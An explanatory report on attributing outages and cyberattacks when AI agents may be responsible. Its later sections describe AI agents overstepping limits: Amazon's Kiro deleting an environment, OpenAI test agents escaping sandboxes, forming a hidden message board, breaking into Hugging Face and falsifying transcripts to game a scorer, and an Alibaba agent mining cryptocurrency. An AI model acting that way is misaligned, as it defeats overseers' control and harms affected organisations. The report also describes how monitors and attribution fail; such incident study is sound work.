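Within days, another explanation emerged, in which AI had contributed to the outages without any AI system misbehaving. AI tools were finding security flaws much faster than before, so organisations were rushing to install fixes, and some fixes broke things. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that AI was pushing companies and agencies to patch many flaws at once on systems never built for that pace. Two unnamed sources went further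 and linked most of the outages to rapid patching, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026).

The NSA outage fits this account well. On 21 October the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency told organisations to patch two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, or take the affected systems offline. Several sources told CBS News (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*) that this patching had brought down the NSA's network, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, publicly agreed. CBS also reports that AI helped find the flaws, but The Vanguard USA cites reporting that it was still unknown whether a person or an AI system had found them.

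For the other five, the evidence for the patching account is weak or points to another cause. The FAA was replacing old telecommunications hardware. Microsoft's defect did arrive in a fix, but the company had rolled that fix out over several weeks and then monitored it for three months, so it was not rushed. HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* reports that Microsoft did not immediately say what the fix was for, so it may or may not have addressed a flaw found by AI. Apple's faulty update could have been a security patch, but the company gave no details. JPMorgan mentioned only a bug, and no cause is given for United's outage. The patching account therefore has good support in one case out of six. It looks like an example of what Rasmussen described, since people used a familiar cause with a known remedy to explain failures that nobody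 had yet examined.

Where the account is right, "AI caused the outage" is true in one sense but badly misleading, because no AI system gained anything or pursued a goal of its own. Hurried patching is then an ordinary cause, and slower, better-tested updates would help more than retraining a model. Still, hurried patching could make a deliberate act harder to find. Engineers who must install hundreds of changes in a week have less time to read each one, and if a harmful change got in among them, they could easily blame the damage on the rush.

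### Whether to presume an ordinary failure

Doug Madory, who studies internet disruptions at the network company Infoblox, advised organisations, "Your default position should be: This is not an attack; this is an outage." Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford University, said it seemed very unlikely that some "common agent", by which he may not have meant an AI, lay behind all the failures, but that nobody could rule it out.

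A cluster of outages can be good evidence that failures have become more common but very weak evidence about whether anyone arranged them. T.J. Marlin, who runs an AI security company, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" in this case and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency, possibly AI. TechRadar reports an analysis by Rohit Krishnan, an AI researcher, that found it was the worst run of outages since August 2013. If failures of this size happened independently and averaged one every six days (an invented rate), the chance of six or more in any given six days would be about 0.06%. But thirteen years contain about 790 such periods, so the chance that at least one of them has six or more would be over a third. If the average rate doubled, perhaps because everyone is changing software faster, the chance for any one period would rise to about 1.7%, and such a cluster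 should occur about once a year.

The details are also evidence against a single agent behind the outages. It would have had to plant a flaw in Microsoft's servers in July, or know of one, and then cause a bad router installation in Arkansas and a failed update at the NSA within the same week. United's failure can't be evidence either way until somebody publishes its cause.

Madory and Lin can both be right, because a presumption is a starting point for an investigation and Lin was talking about what the investigation had established. Engineers who presume an ordinary failure will restore service sooner, and most failures are ordinary. The presumption does harm only if nobody tests it once the service is running. Someone would have needed to test it after OpenAI's internal outage of 4 July 2026, which involved AI agents. In November, few people outside the affected organisations had the job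 of doing this. The federal board that reviews major cyber incidents had had no members since January 2025 (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*), so those organisations largely investigated themselves. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, wanted a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the assumption that the outages were business as usual and to report by 1 December.

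### The dispute over Amazon's coding agent

An earlier and much smaller outage shows that the cause can be disputed even when an AI agent's involvement is not in doubt. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour outage of a tool that helps customers track their spending. The outage affected one region in mainland China. Sources told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, fix a problem without supervision, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the presence of an AI tool was a coincidence. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* gives both versions.

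The accounts are compatible. If the sources are right, the outage required both the agent's choice to delete the environment and permissions that allowed it. Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, and the broad permissions would have done no harm that day if the agent had chosen more cautiously. When Amazon says the cause was "not AI", it treats the permissions, one of two necessary conditions, as the cause.

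Calling Kiro's involvement a "coincidence" is a stronger claim, and Amazon could test it by comparing how often Kiro and engineers with the same permissions try to delete the environment when faced with the same problem. If the rates are similar, Kiro's involvement was incidental. If engineers almost never try it, Kiro made the outage much more likely, whoever set the permissions. Amazon would need a record of these attempts, including the ones that access controls blocked.

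There is no sign of power-seeking here. Deleting the environment gained Kiro nothing, and it was apparently trying to do the job the engineers had given it. But after a worse event, a company could nearly always make the same argument, that the agent acted within permissions someone should have narrowed, and it would nearly always be right.

Amazon addressed the cause it had named by adding safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. This should help whichever explanation is right, because a second person can stop a rash deletion whether an engineer or an agent proposes it. But peer review doesn't make the agent less likely to treat deletion as a repair. Anyone else who gives Kiro broad permissions and no reviewer would still be exposed to that risk, and Amazon has little reason to warn them because it attributed the outage to access controls.

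## Cyberattacks: what investigators can establish about who acted

Engineers can repair an outage without asking who caused it. Cyberattack investigators have decades of practice in tracing damage to a computer back to the people behind it, but most of their methods rely on the assumption that people were behind it.

### The machine, the operator and the responsible party

Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates three levels of attribution: to a machine, to the human operator who launched the attack, and to the party ultimately responsible. The answers can differ widely, as in his hypothetical attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The commands come from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which a Chinese citizen in Greece has hijacked. The hijacker belongs to a Russian crime group whose leader had dinner two weeks earlier with a friend in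 Russia's security service. They didn't discuss hacking, but the friend mentioned that something at the San Francisco site was causing him problems.

Investigators can use network records to trace the attack from the San Francisco computer to Karen's, and from hers to Greece. The records can't show that George was at the keyboard, since someone might have stolen his password. Investigators need other evidence for that, such as a message in which George asked about the site's security eight days before the attack. Even if they knew all the facts, they would still need law and policy to decide whether to blame George, the crime group, Russia, China or Greece. How much they need to establish depends on what the victim wants to do. Blocking Karen's computer may stop the attack for now, but a prosecutor needs to identify George, and a government considering sanctions needs to know whom he was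 working for.

Investigators first have to decide whether anyone meant to cause harm. A missile can miss its target because of an accidental flaw in its software, or because someone aimed it at a shadow. Lin notes that people usually ask who was responsible only after concluding there was foul play.

### Evidence that comes in degrees

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as a judgement that can be better or worse, not a case that investigators either solve or fail to solve. The judgement is built from three layers of analysis. Technical analysts ask how the intruders got in. Operational analysts combine those findings with other information to work out what kind of attack it was and what sort of attacker could have carried it out. Strategic analysts ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical layer to the strategic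 one, since a computer's files may show exactly how an intruder entered but rarely show a motive.

Most clues are weak on their own. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. One clue was that the intruders' computers checked for instructions during business hours in Shanghai and stopped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Rid and Buchanan point out that such patterns are easy to fake. Clues are more convincing when several from different sources agree. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used website registration records to trace an intruder's online name, "cpyy", to a man called Chen Ping. The researcher then used details in Chen's online photographs to find a Shanghai building that was the headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

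Governments can draw on more sources than companies can. After foreign spies broke into US military and research networks in the late 1990s, American investigators supplemented the network records with intercepted communications and human informants. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. The investigation took time and money that governments don't spend on every incident. Rid and Buchanan warn that victims may barely investigate an intrusion that causes no obvious damage. An AI system that sought access without causing damage could benefit from this.

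### When the operator may be an AI agent

Lin mentions that an attacker could be a program someone set to run autonomously, and a journal version of *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes the perpetrator as "often" a human being. The possibility of a non-human attacker matters more now that an AI agent can be the operator, as in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

To trace the computers used in an attack by an AI agent, investigators would have an extra one to find, because the agent's commands may come from a rented server while the model runs in a data centre elsewhere. Rid and Buchanan consider rented infrastructure a useful lead because the service provider may have registration records. But if an agent rents a server through its employer's account, those records identify the employer, who may know nothing about it. The computer running the model could be more helpful,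 because a company that hosts a model can keep a record of every instruction the agent received and every action it took. That is far more than investigators could hope to learn about a human attacker. They would not have this record if the agent ran on a downloaded copy of the model, on a computer whose owner kept no logs.

AI agents change attribution most at the operator level. Investigators connected Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, with a later spying program called Duqu because the two shared code that was not widely available. Two intrusions by agents with the same weights might look very alike, but if thousands of customers use that model, the resemblance is weak evidence that one agent carried out both. Lin makes a similar point about fingerprints and typing rhythms, which identify someone only if investigators have a record to compare them with. A database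 of models' habits might identify the model, but investigators would still need to find out which running copy acted, whose passwords it used and what instructions it was following.

Many of the clues that expose people would also be missing if an AI agent carried out the attack. An agent doesn't keep working hours that suggest where it is, can write in any language it likes, and has no personal photographs. Rid and Buchanan find it reassuring that attackers reliably make mistakes. The man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he also used to ask for technical help, in a post that gave an email address containing his real name. An agent has no such personal history, but it can still make mistakes, for instance by using a password that only one company's agents had.

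An AI agent has no nationality, so international tensions are a poor guide to who was responsible. Asking who benefited, another standard step, also helps less. Computing power, money and access are useful for almost any goal, so investigators could learn little from an agent's gains about what it wanted, or whether it wanted anything beyond finishing its task. The possible culprits include the person who gave the agent its instructions, the company that deployed it, the developer that trained it and an outsider who hijacked it. It is also possible that nobody intended the attack.

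Lin's discussion of a rogue sea captain suggests one way governments could treat a company that blames its AI agent for an intrusion. If a warship from the fictional country of Elbonia fired on an American ship, the United States would hold Elbonia responsible unless Elbonia could show that the captain had acted alone, perhaps by handing over his orders and radio messages. Under the same rule, a company would answer for its agent's intrusion unless it opened its logs to show that the agent had acted alone. It could not blame a rogue AI for something its managers had ordered. No such convention exists for cyberattacks, and some cases would fall between an ordered attack and a rogue one. Lin describes organisations in which a leader states a general aim and a subordinate goes further than the leader wanted. An AI agent with a vague instruction and broad permissions could easily do the same.

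### Four cases that people misread

Stuxnet, a self-copying computer program, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant for more than a year. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by someone inside the country. Stuxnet also hid from the plant's operators what was happening to the machines. European security researchers discovered the program because it was infecting computers worldwide, and they found that it would do damage only where equipment was set up like that at Natanz. If it had never spread beyond the plant, the Iranians might have kept replacing parts without learning the cause.

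Once researchers had a copy of Stuxnet, its sophistication narrowed the list of suspects. Whoever wrote it knew technical details of the Iranian centrifuges that were hard to obtain, and probably needed similar centrifuges to test it on. Rid and Buchanan conclude that no private group, and few governments, could have done that. Part of this reasoning is weaker now, because AI agents can supply expertise that once implied a large team. An agent would still have trouble acquiring centrifuges for testing without anyone noticing.

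In early 2000, a newly installed control system for the sewers of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Staff lost control of pumps, some alarms sounded falsely and others failed to sound, and pumping stations' settings changed. These problems could have been mistaken for trouble with new equipment. The contractor that had installed the system investigated and attributed many of them to an insider's intrusions, according to a case study by CyOTE (2025), a US programme on the security of industrial control systems. MITRE ATT&CK's *Maroochy Water Breach*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, says that the attacker temporarily shut an investigator out of the network. A fault could also do that, but a fault is less likely to occur just when someone is investigating.

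Finding the cause did not reveal who the man was. He released 800,000 litres of raw sewage, some of it into local parks and rivers. According to Control Global's *A tale of two cities water attacks*, he was caught at a traffic stop after remotely opening the discharge valves for the 46th time. An AI agent could not have been caught this way, so the contractor would have had to find how it was getting into the system and block that access.

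In the other two cases people did suspect an attack. One hit the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, with malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer. Some evidence pointed to North Korea, but US officials concluded that Russian military intelligence had carried out the attack and used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky also found that the attackers had forged a clue by copying a hidden record of programming tools from a North Korean group's earlier malware. The record didn't match the code it was attached to. Forging a clue is easier than making it agree with everything else investigators can check. A state that wanted to imitate a rogue AI agent might have less to forge, since it could carry out the attack with a widely used model.

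The fourth case was probably a false alarm. In February 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that a hacker had taken remote control of a computer at the town's water plant and tried to add a dangerous amount of lye. An operator reversed the change. CyOTE (2025) cites officials who said the water supply would not have been affected for 24 to 36 hours and that the plant had alarms for dangerous chemical levels. Two years after the event, a former city manager said an employee had probably made the change by mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. Control Global states outright that it was operator error.

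By then, according to Control Global, the US Environmental Protection Agency had used the hacking story about Oldsmar to support cybersecurity requirements for water systems. CyOTE's case study still analyses the incident as an attack and identifies 23 observable signs of the techniques involved. The requirements may be worthwhile anyway, but stronger passwords won't stop an authorised employee from entering the wrong number. A limit on how much lye the controls accept would help whether an employee, a hacker or an AI agent entered the number.

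### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Officials may have to respond before investigators can tell who acted. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports how people handled this problem in a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which players take official roles and respond to an invented crisis. RAND, an American research organisation, ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each two-hour session had 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US government officials, 11 of them in the fourth session. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

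The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, they learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports described similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players had to recommend a response and ways to prevent further attacks. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

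In the first turn, players' preferred responses depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, particularly around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they thought they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread. The United States could hardly mobilise forces against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation on computer security. If players wrongly blamed China for an AI's attack, preparing for war might therefore destroy the cooperation needed to contain the AI.

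Players looked for measures that would make sense regardless of who was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They doubted that the government could shut down selected systems quickly, because private companies own most of them and no one had a list of the most vulnerable ones. They also wanted ways to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

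In the second turn, players wanted to strike back at the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Players in every session thought international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before any such crisis. They also wanted to know what a rogue agent might be trying to achieve, so that they could communicate with it. Some thought the public should destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

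The exercise is good evidence that the choice of suspect can change what officials want to do. It is not evidence about how likely such an attack is, or whether investigators could trace one within a week, because the organisers gave players the answer. It also can't show whether officials would think of an AI cause unprompted, because it belonged to a series about advanced AI and the options in the first turn included containing AI agents. Smith and colleagues don't count how many players favoured each response, and they changed the scenario slightly between sessions. They aimed to find questions and gaps that governments should prepare for, which four sessions can do reasonably well.

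*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes later exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, so the culprits were not in doubt. The officials still spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and they had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks. If they had needed to establish whether the model itself had acted, their main source of evidence would have been the developer, which had the most to lose from the answer.

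### How suspicion of one attacker emboldens others

A government's threat to retaliate deters attackers less if they expect somebody else to be blamed. Baliga and colleagues model this mathematically, with several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to use it. The defender then receives a signal, which represents all the available evidence, such as the style of the malicious code and the location of the servers. One possible signal is that everything looks normal. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

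The defender can make three kinds of error. In a false alarm, it perceives an attack when there was none. In 2018, the Democratic Party reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers its Michigan branch had hired. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack, as Iran did with Stuxnet. In a misidentification, it blames the wrong attacker. In 1998, US officials blamed Iraq for break-ins at military networks that were the work of three teenagers in California and Israel. If officials blamed China for an AI agent's attack, that would be a misidentification. They would also have failed to detect the AI's role, because they would have attributed the attack to ordinary human politics.

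The defender uses Bayes' rule. In simplified notation, the probability that attacker *i* is guilty after a particular signal is

*qᵢsᵢ* / (*q₀s₀* + *q₁s₁* + … + *qₙsₙ*),

where *qᵢ* is the probability, before any evidence, that *i* attacked, and *sᵢ* is the probability of the signal if *i* did. *q₀* and *s₀* are the same quantities for the case in which nobody attacked. Retaliating against an innocent party costs the defender 1, and retaliating against anyone brings it a benefit *y*, which is less than 1. It therefore retaliates when the probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*. An attacker also loses 1 if it suffers retaliation, so it attacks when its gain from doing so is greater than the resulting increase in its risk of retaliation.

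Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B are equally likely to get an opportunity to attack, that each uses half of its opportunities, that there are no false alarms, and that the evidence never distinguishes between them. After an attack, each is 50% likely to be guilty. If *y* is 0.6, the defender retaliates against anyone whose probability of guilt is above 40%, so it retaliates against both. Now A becomes more aggressive and uses 90% of its opportunities. The probability that B was responsible for any given attack falls to about 36%, so the defender no longer retaliates against B. B can then use up to 60% of its opportunities without facing retaliation, even though it has had no contact with A and conceals its attacks no better than before.

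In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and colleagues argue against dealing with adversaries one at a time, because concentrating on China and Russia tempts others to become more aggressive. AI agents could add to this problem. If officials expect China to be behind every serious attack, they are less likely to recognise an intrusion by an AI agent. If they come to expect rogue AI, China or anyone else can attack with less fear of blame. Their model also predicts that attackers will more often imitate parties that are already aggressive, so a wave of real AI intrusions would give states more reason to fake one.

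Better evidence usually strengthens deterrence, but not always. In the model, reducing false alarms always does, because each remaining alarm becomes more convincing. Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the newly detected ones are hard to attribute. In one example, Iran begins detecting every Israeli attack, but many of them look like Saudi attacks. Iran is then no longer confident enough to retaliate against either country, so both attack at every opportunity. Before the change, Israel attacked 80% of the time and Saudi Arabia 50%.

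More precise evidence can also make attacks more likely. In another example, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but the code appears in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. When it is missing, American officials begin to doubt evidence that would once have been enough for them to retaliate. North Korea's probability of attacking rises from a quarter to a third. A test that proves an AI agent's involvement but often fails to detect it could have the same effect. Investigators might treat a negative result as stronger evidence of innocence than it is, or officials might refuse to act without a positive one.

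### If the attacker does not respond to threats

In the model, attackers know roughly how likely retaliation is and would rather avoid it. An AI agent might be unable to foresee retaliation, might not care whether it keeps running, or might never learn of the threat. The model can represent such an attacker by setting its gain from attacking above 1, so that it attacks whatever the risk. The prospect of shutdown or retraining might still deter a system that meets Carlsmith's conditions for planning and caring about later results.

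Bayes' rule can still assign suspicion when one suspect is an agent that nothing can deter, because the calculation depends on how often each party attacks, not why. Such an agent would draw some suspicion away from states, which do respond to threats, so states would attack more. A more aggressive China would likewise draw suspicion away from the agent, but the agent would attack just as often as before.

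Acting against the right target also remains worthwhile. Baliga and colleagues list several benefits of retaliation, and one of them, disrupting an attack in progress, doesn't depend on the attacker fearing punishment. Engineers can revoke an agent's passwords and shut down its copies. This requires more precise attribution than a threat does. A government can threaten a whole country without knowing which officer carried out the attack, but engineers who shut down the wrong agent leave the attacker running and may interrupt a service that people need.

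Threats can still influence the people who decide what an agent is able to do. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender that can commit in advance should direct its extra threats at the attackers who are easiest to deter, even if others are more aggressive. By the same reasoning, if agents don't respond to threats, governments could threaten the companies that train and deploy them, which do respond to fines and lost customers. A company that expects to pay for its agent's intrusions has a reason to limit the agent's permissions beforehand, but it also has a reason to call an intrusion an outage. And if an agent has copied itself to servers that no company admits to running, governments may have nobody to threaten.

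## AI agents first taken for an outage or an outside attacker

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is documented well enough to show what each company knew and concluded at each stage. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing the agents responsible. Its staff detected the agents' activity on 27 June but let the tests continue. They detected it again after an outage on 4 July and restarted the tests. Hugging Face later detected a break-in and worked out that AI agents had carried it out, but did not know whose they were. The two companies established that the agents were OpenAI's on 20 July, largely by accident.

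### Two warnings inside OpenAI

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents could install software packages from Artifactory, a storage service they all shared.

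Agents had already misused this service during training. On 12 May, one left a note there asking whether another agent had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board, along with internet access that the rules did not allow, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August.

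On 27 June a security tool raised an alert because something was probing computers on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They had correctly identified the machines and the operators, two of Lin's levels of attribution, but misjudged whether the agents were still doing their assigned task. OpenAI does not explain the advice. Agents in a hacking test will do things that look like hacking, so the staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. OpenAI later established that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before the alert.

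Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. While restoring it the next day, responders noticed an unauthorised account and other evidence of a security breach. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used, and reported it to the manufacturer. OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

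Within a day, the responders realized that what they had taken for an outage was a breach, and they found a real flaw. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or see why the agents' communication mattered, although responders had come across the board on 27 June. The repair fixed the software but did not change the agents. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

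OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the activity while the first message board was in use. The company later reviewed the training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing systems outside their task, and that they did so more often as training went on. As with the configuration file in the invented outage, repairing the software could not have changed that.

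### Two investigations of one intrusion

On 10 July agents found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of the company's production systems and copied private data and code. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security signals, detected the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

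Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July. The company had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, and blocked the requests. It then used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. The company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, drawing partly on the agents' own logs from a computer they had used. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes this reconstruction.

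From this evidence Hugging Face correctly concluded that autonomous agents had carried out the whole intrusion. It did not know which model they ran on, and considered either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a downloadable one without such safeguards. Either would suggest an outsider misusing AI, and the company reported the incident to law enforcement. The agents were in fact OpenAI's own models, which had got out of a test OpenAI was running, so neither possibility was right. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the disclosure as the victim's view, which only OpenAI could complete.

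When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did not yet know of its own connection to the intrusion. It was asking as a customer whether its data had been affected. Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs within six hours, but they still saw no connection with Hugging Face. The agents' activity that day was a separate incident, directed at OpenAI's own systems.

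During its investigation, OpenAI examined files that agents had stored in an account at another company, which it calls Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that two had already been replaced because of the July break-in. OpenAI had called to warn a possible victim and discovered that OpenAI itself was the source of the attack, a detail that Willison (2026) calls his favourite of the story in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI publicly acknowledged that it was the source the next day.

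The matching credentials alone might not have been enough, because users had exposed some of the credentials that the agents exploited, and a different intruder could have found the same ones. But in its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1. An unrelated intruder would have been very unlikely to leave all three traces.

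The companies were already in contact on 17 July and might have made the connection then. OpenAI asked whether it was a victim, as most customers would, but apparently nobody asked whether it was the source. If Hugging Face had found the server name by then, the second question could have settled the matter three days earlier.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the investigators learned in six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of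 them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher and one of the three investigators, at first assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. This was also the common public explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, for instance, describes an AI that thought the company might have the answer key on its servers. The inference was reasonable, since the agents searched for material about their tests and downloaded private collections of it.

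The transcripts and messages suggested instead that the agents hoped to find out at Hugging Face how an automated scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved as intended because of a mistake in the test, which the test's creators estimate affects 30–40% of tasks. Within hours of starting the main message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got their answers and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the answers they already had would have passed.

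Cotra's first assumption was wrong because the agents had little reason to steal answers they could already produce. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this from its own records. An agent looking for answers might download the same private files as one looking for information about the scorer, so the downloads gave little indication of which motive was at work. Telling the two apart required the agents' reasoning and messages.

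Wijk and colleagues also tried to count the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. They had an AI model label every motive it found in the transcripts.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
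| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

*Selected reasons from the count by Wijk and colleagues. An agent could have several.*

The first two figures are too close to settle the question. When the model picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The order of events is better evidence, because the agents had the answers more than two days before the attack began.

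Two-thirds of the agents showed an interest in access they did not need at the time but might find useful later (third row). This makes their behavior partial power-seeking, even though their final goal was only to pass a test.

The motive remains in dispute. OpenAI writes in its own report, published the same day, that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the main reason for the attack was to learn how to trick the scorer. The motive affects what would prevent another attack. If the agents wanted answers, storing the answers more securely might have been enough, but it would not have stopped agents that already had them. Removing impossible tasks should help in either case. In OpenAI's version of the test, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been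 solved by any model, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### How much the investigation can support

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how it had handled the warnings. They could not question the main research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

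The investigators needed that access because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. It had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators found no instance of it lying to them, but doubted they would have caught one.

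The agents had also falsified parts of the record, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that did not match what the agent had done. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. More thorough falsification would have been harder to find, but the investigators would then have expected some intermediate cases, and they found none.

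They also checked the board against the transcripts by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The evidence for the scale of the cooperation therefore comes from two sets of records that agree, while the findings about motive depend much more on the written reasoning and on an AI model's interpretation of it.

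### The ROME incident

Staff at the Chinese company Alibaba also looked first for an ordinary security problem when an agent misbehaved. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the company trained ROME, a model for programming and other multi-step tasks. Early one morning, a firewall reported a burst of serious violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

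The team suspected a badly configured network or an outside break-in. Both were sensible guesses, since intruders often use other people's servers to mine cryptocurrency. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals in several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the actions that caused it. Nobody had asked the agent to take these actions, and its tasks did not require them.

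The timing alone would not have ruled out every other cause. Malicious software in one of the training tasks, for example, might also have run only when the agent executed code. The logs are stronger evidence that the agent was responsible because they show it choosing the actions, but they are much less help in explaining why it chose them. The paper calls the behaviour a side effect of training, but includes none of the agent's reasoning and does not say how many episodes there were. An agent in a training run would have had no obvious use for cryptocurrency.

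OpenAI's responders had made the same kind of match on 27 June, when they traced an alert to a particular set of agents. The Alibaba team treated its match as the discovery of a problem, while OpenAI's staff let the run continue. The tasks may explain part of the difference. The Alibaba agent's programming task didn't involve mining cryptocurrency, so the mining was good evidence that it had gone beyond its instructions. Agents in a hacking test might probe a network whether or not they had left their task, so the same sort of alert was much weaker evidence for OpenAI's staff.

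### Whether later agents would leave fewer clues

Cotra thinks people may not get such clear evidence again. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, she says the agents she studied hardly considered humans at all. The agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July were, in her words, "really loud" as soon as they gained wide access, and security staff soon shut them down.

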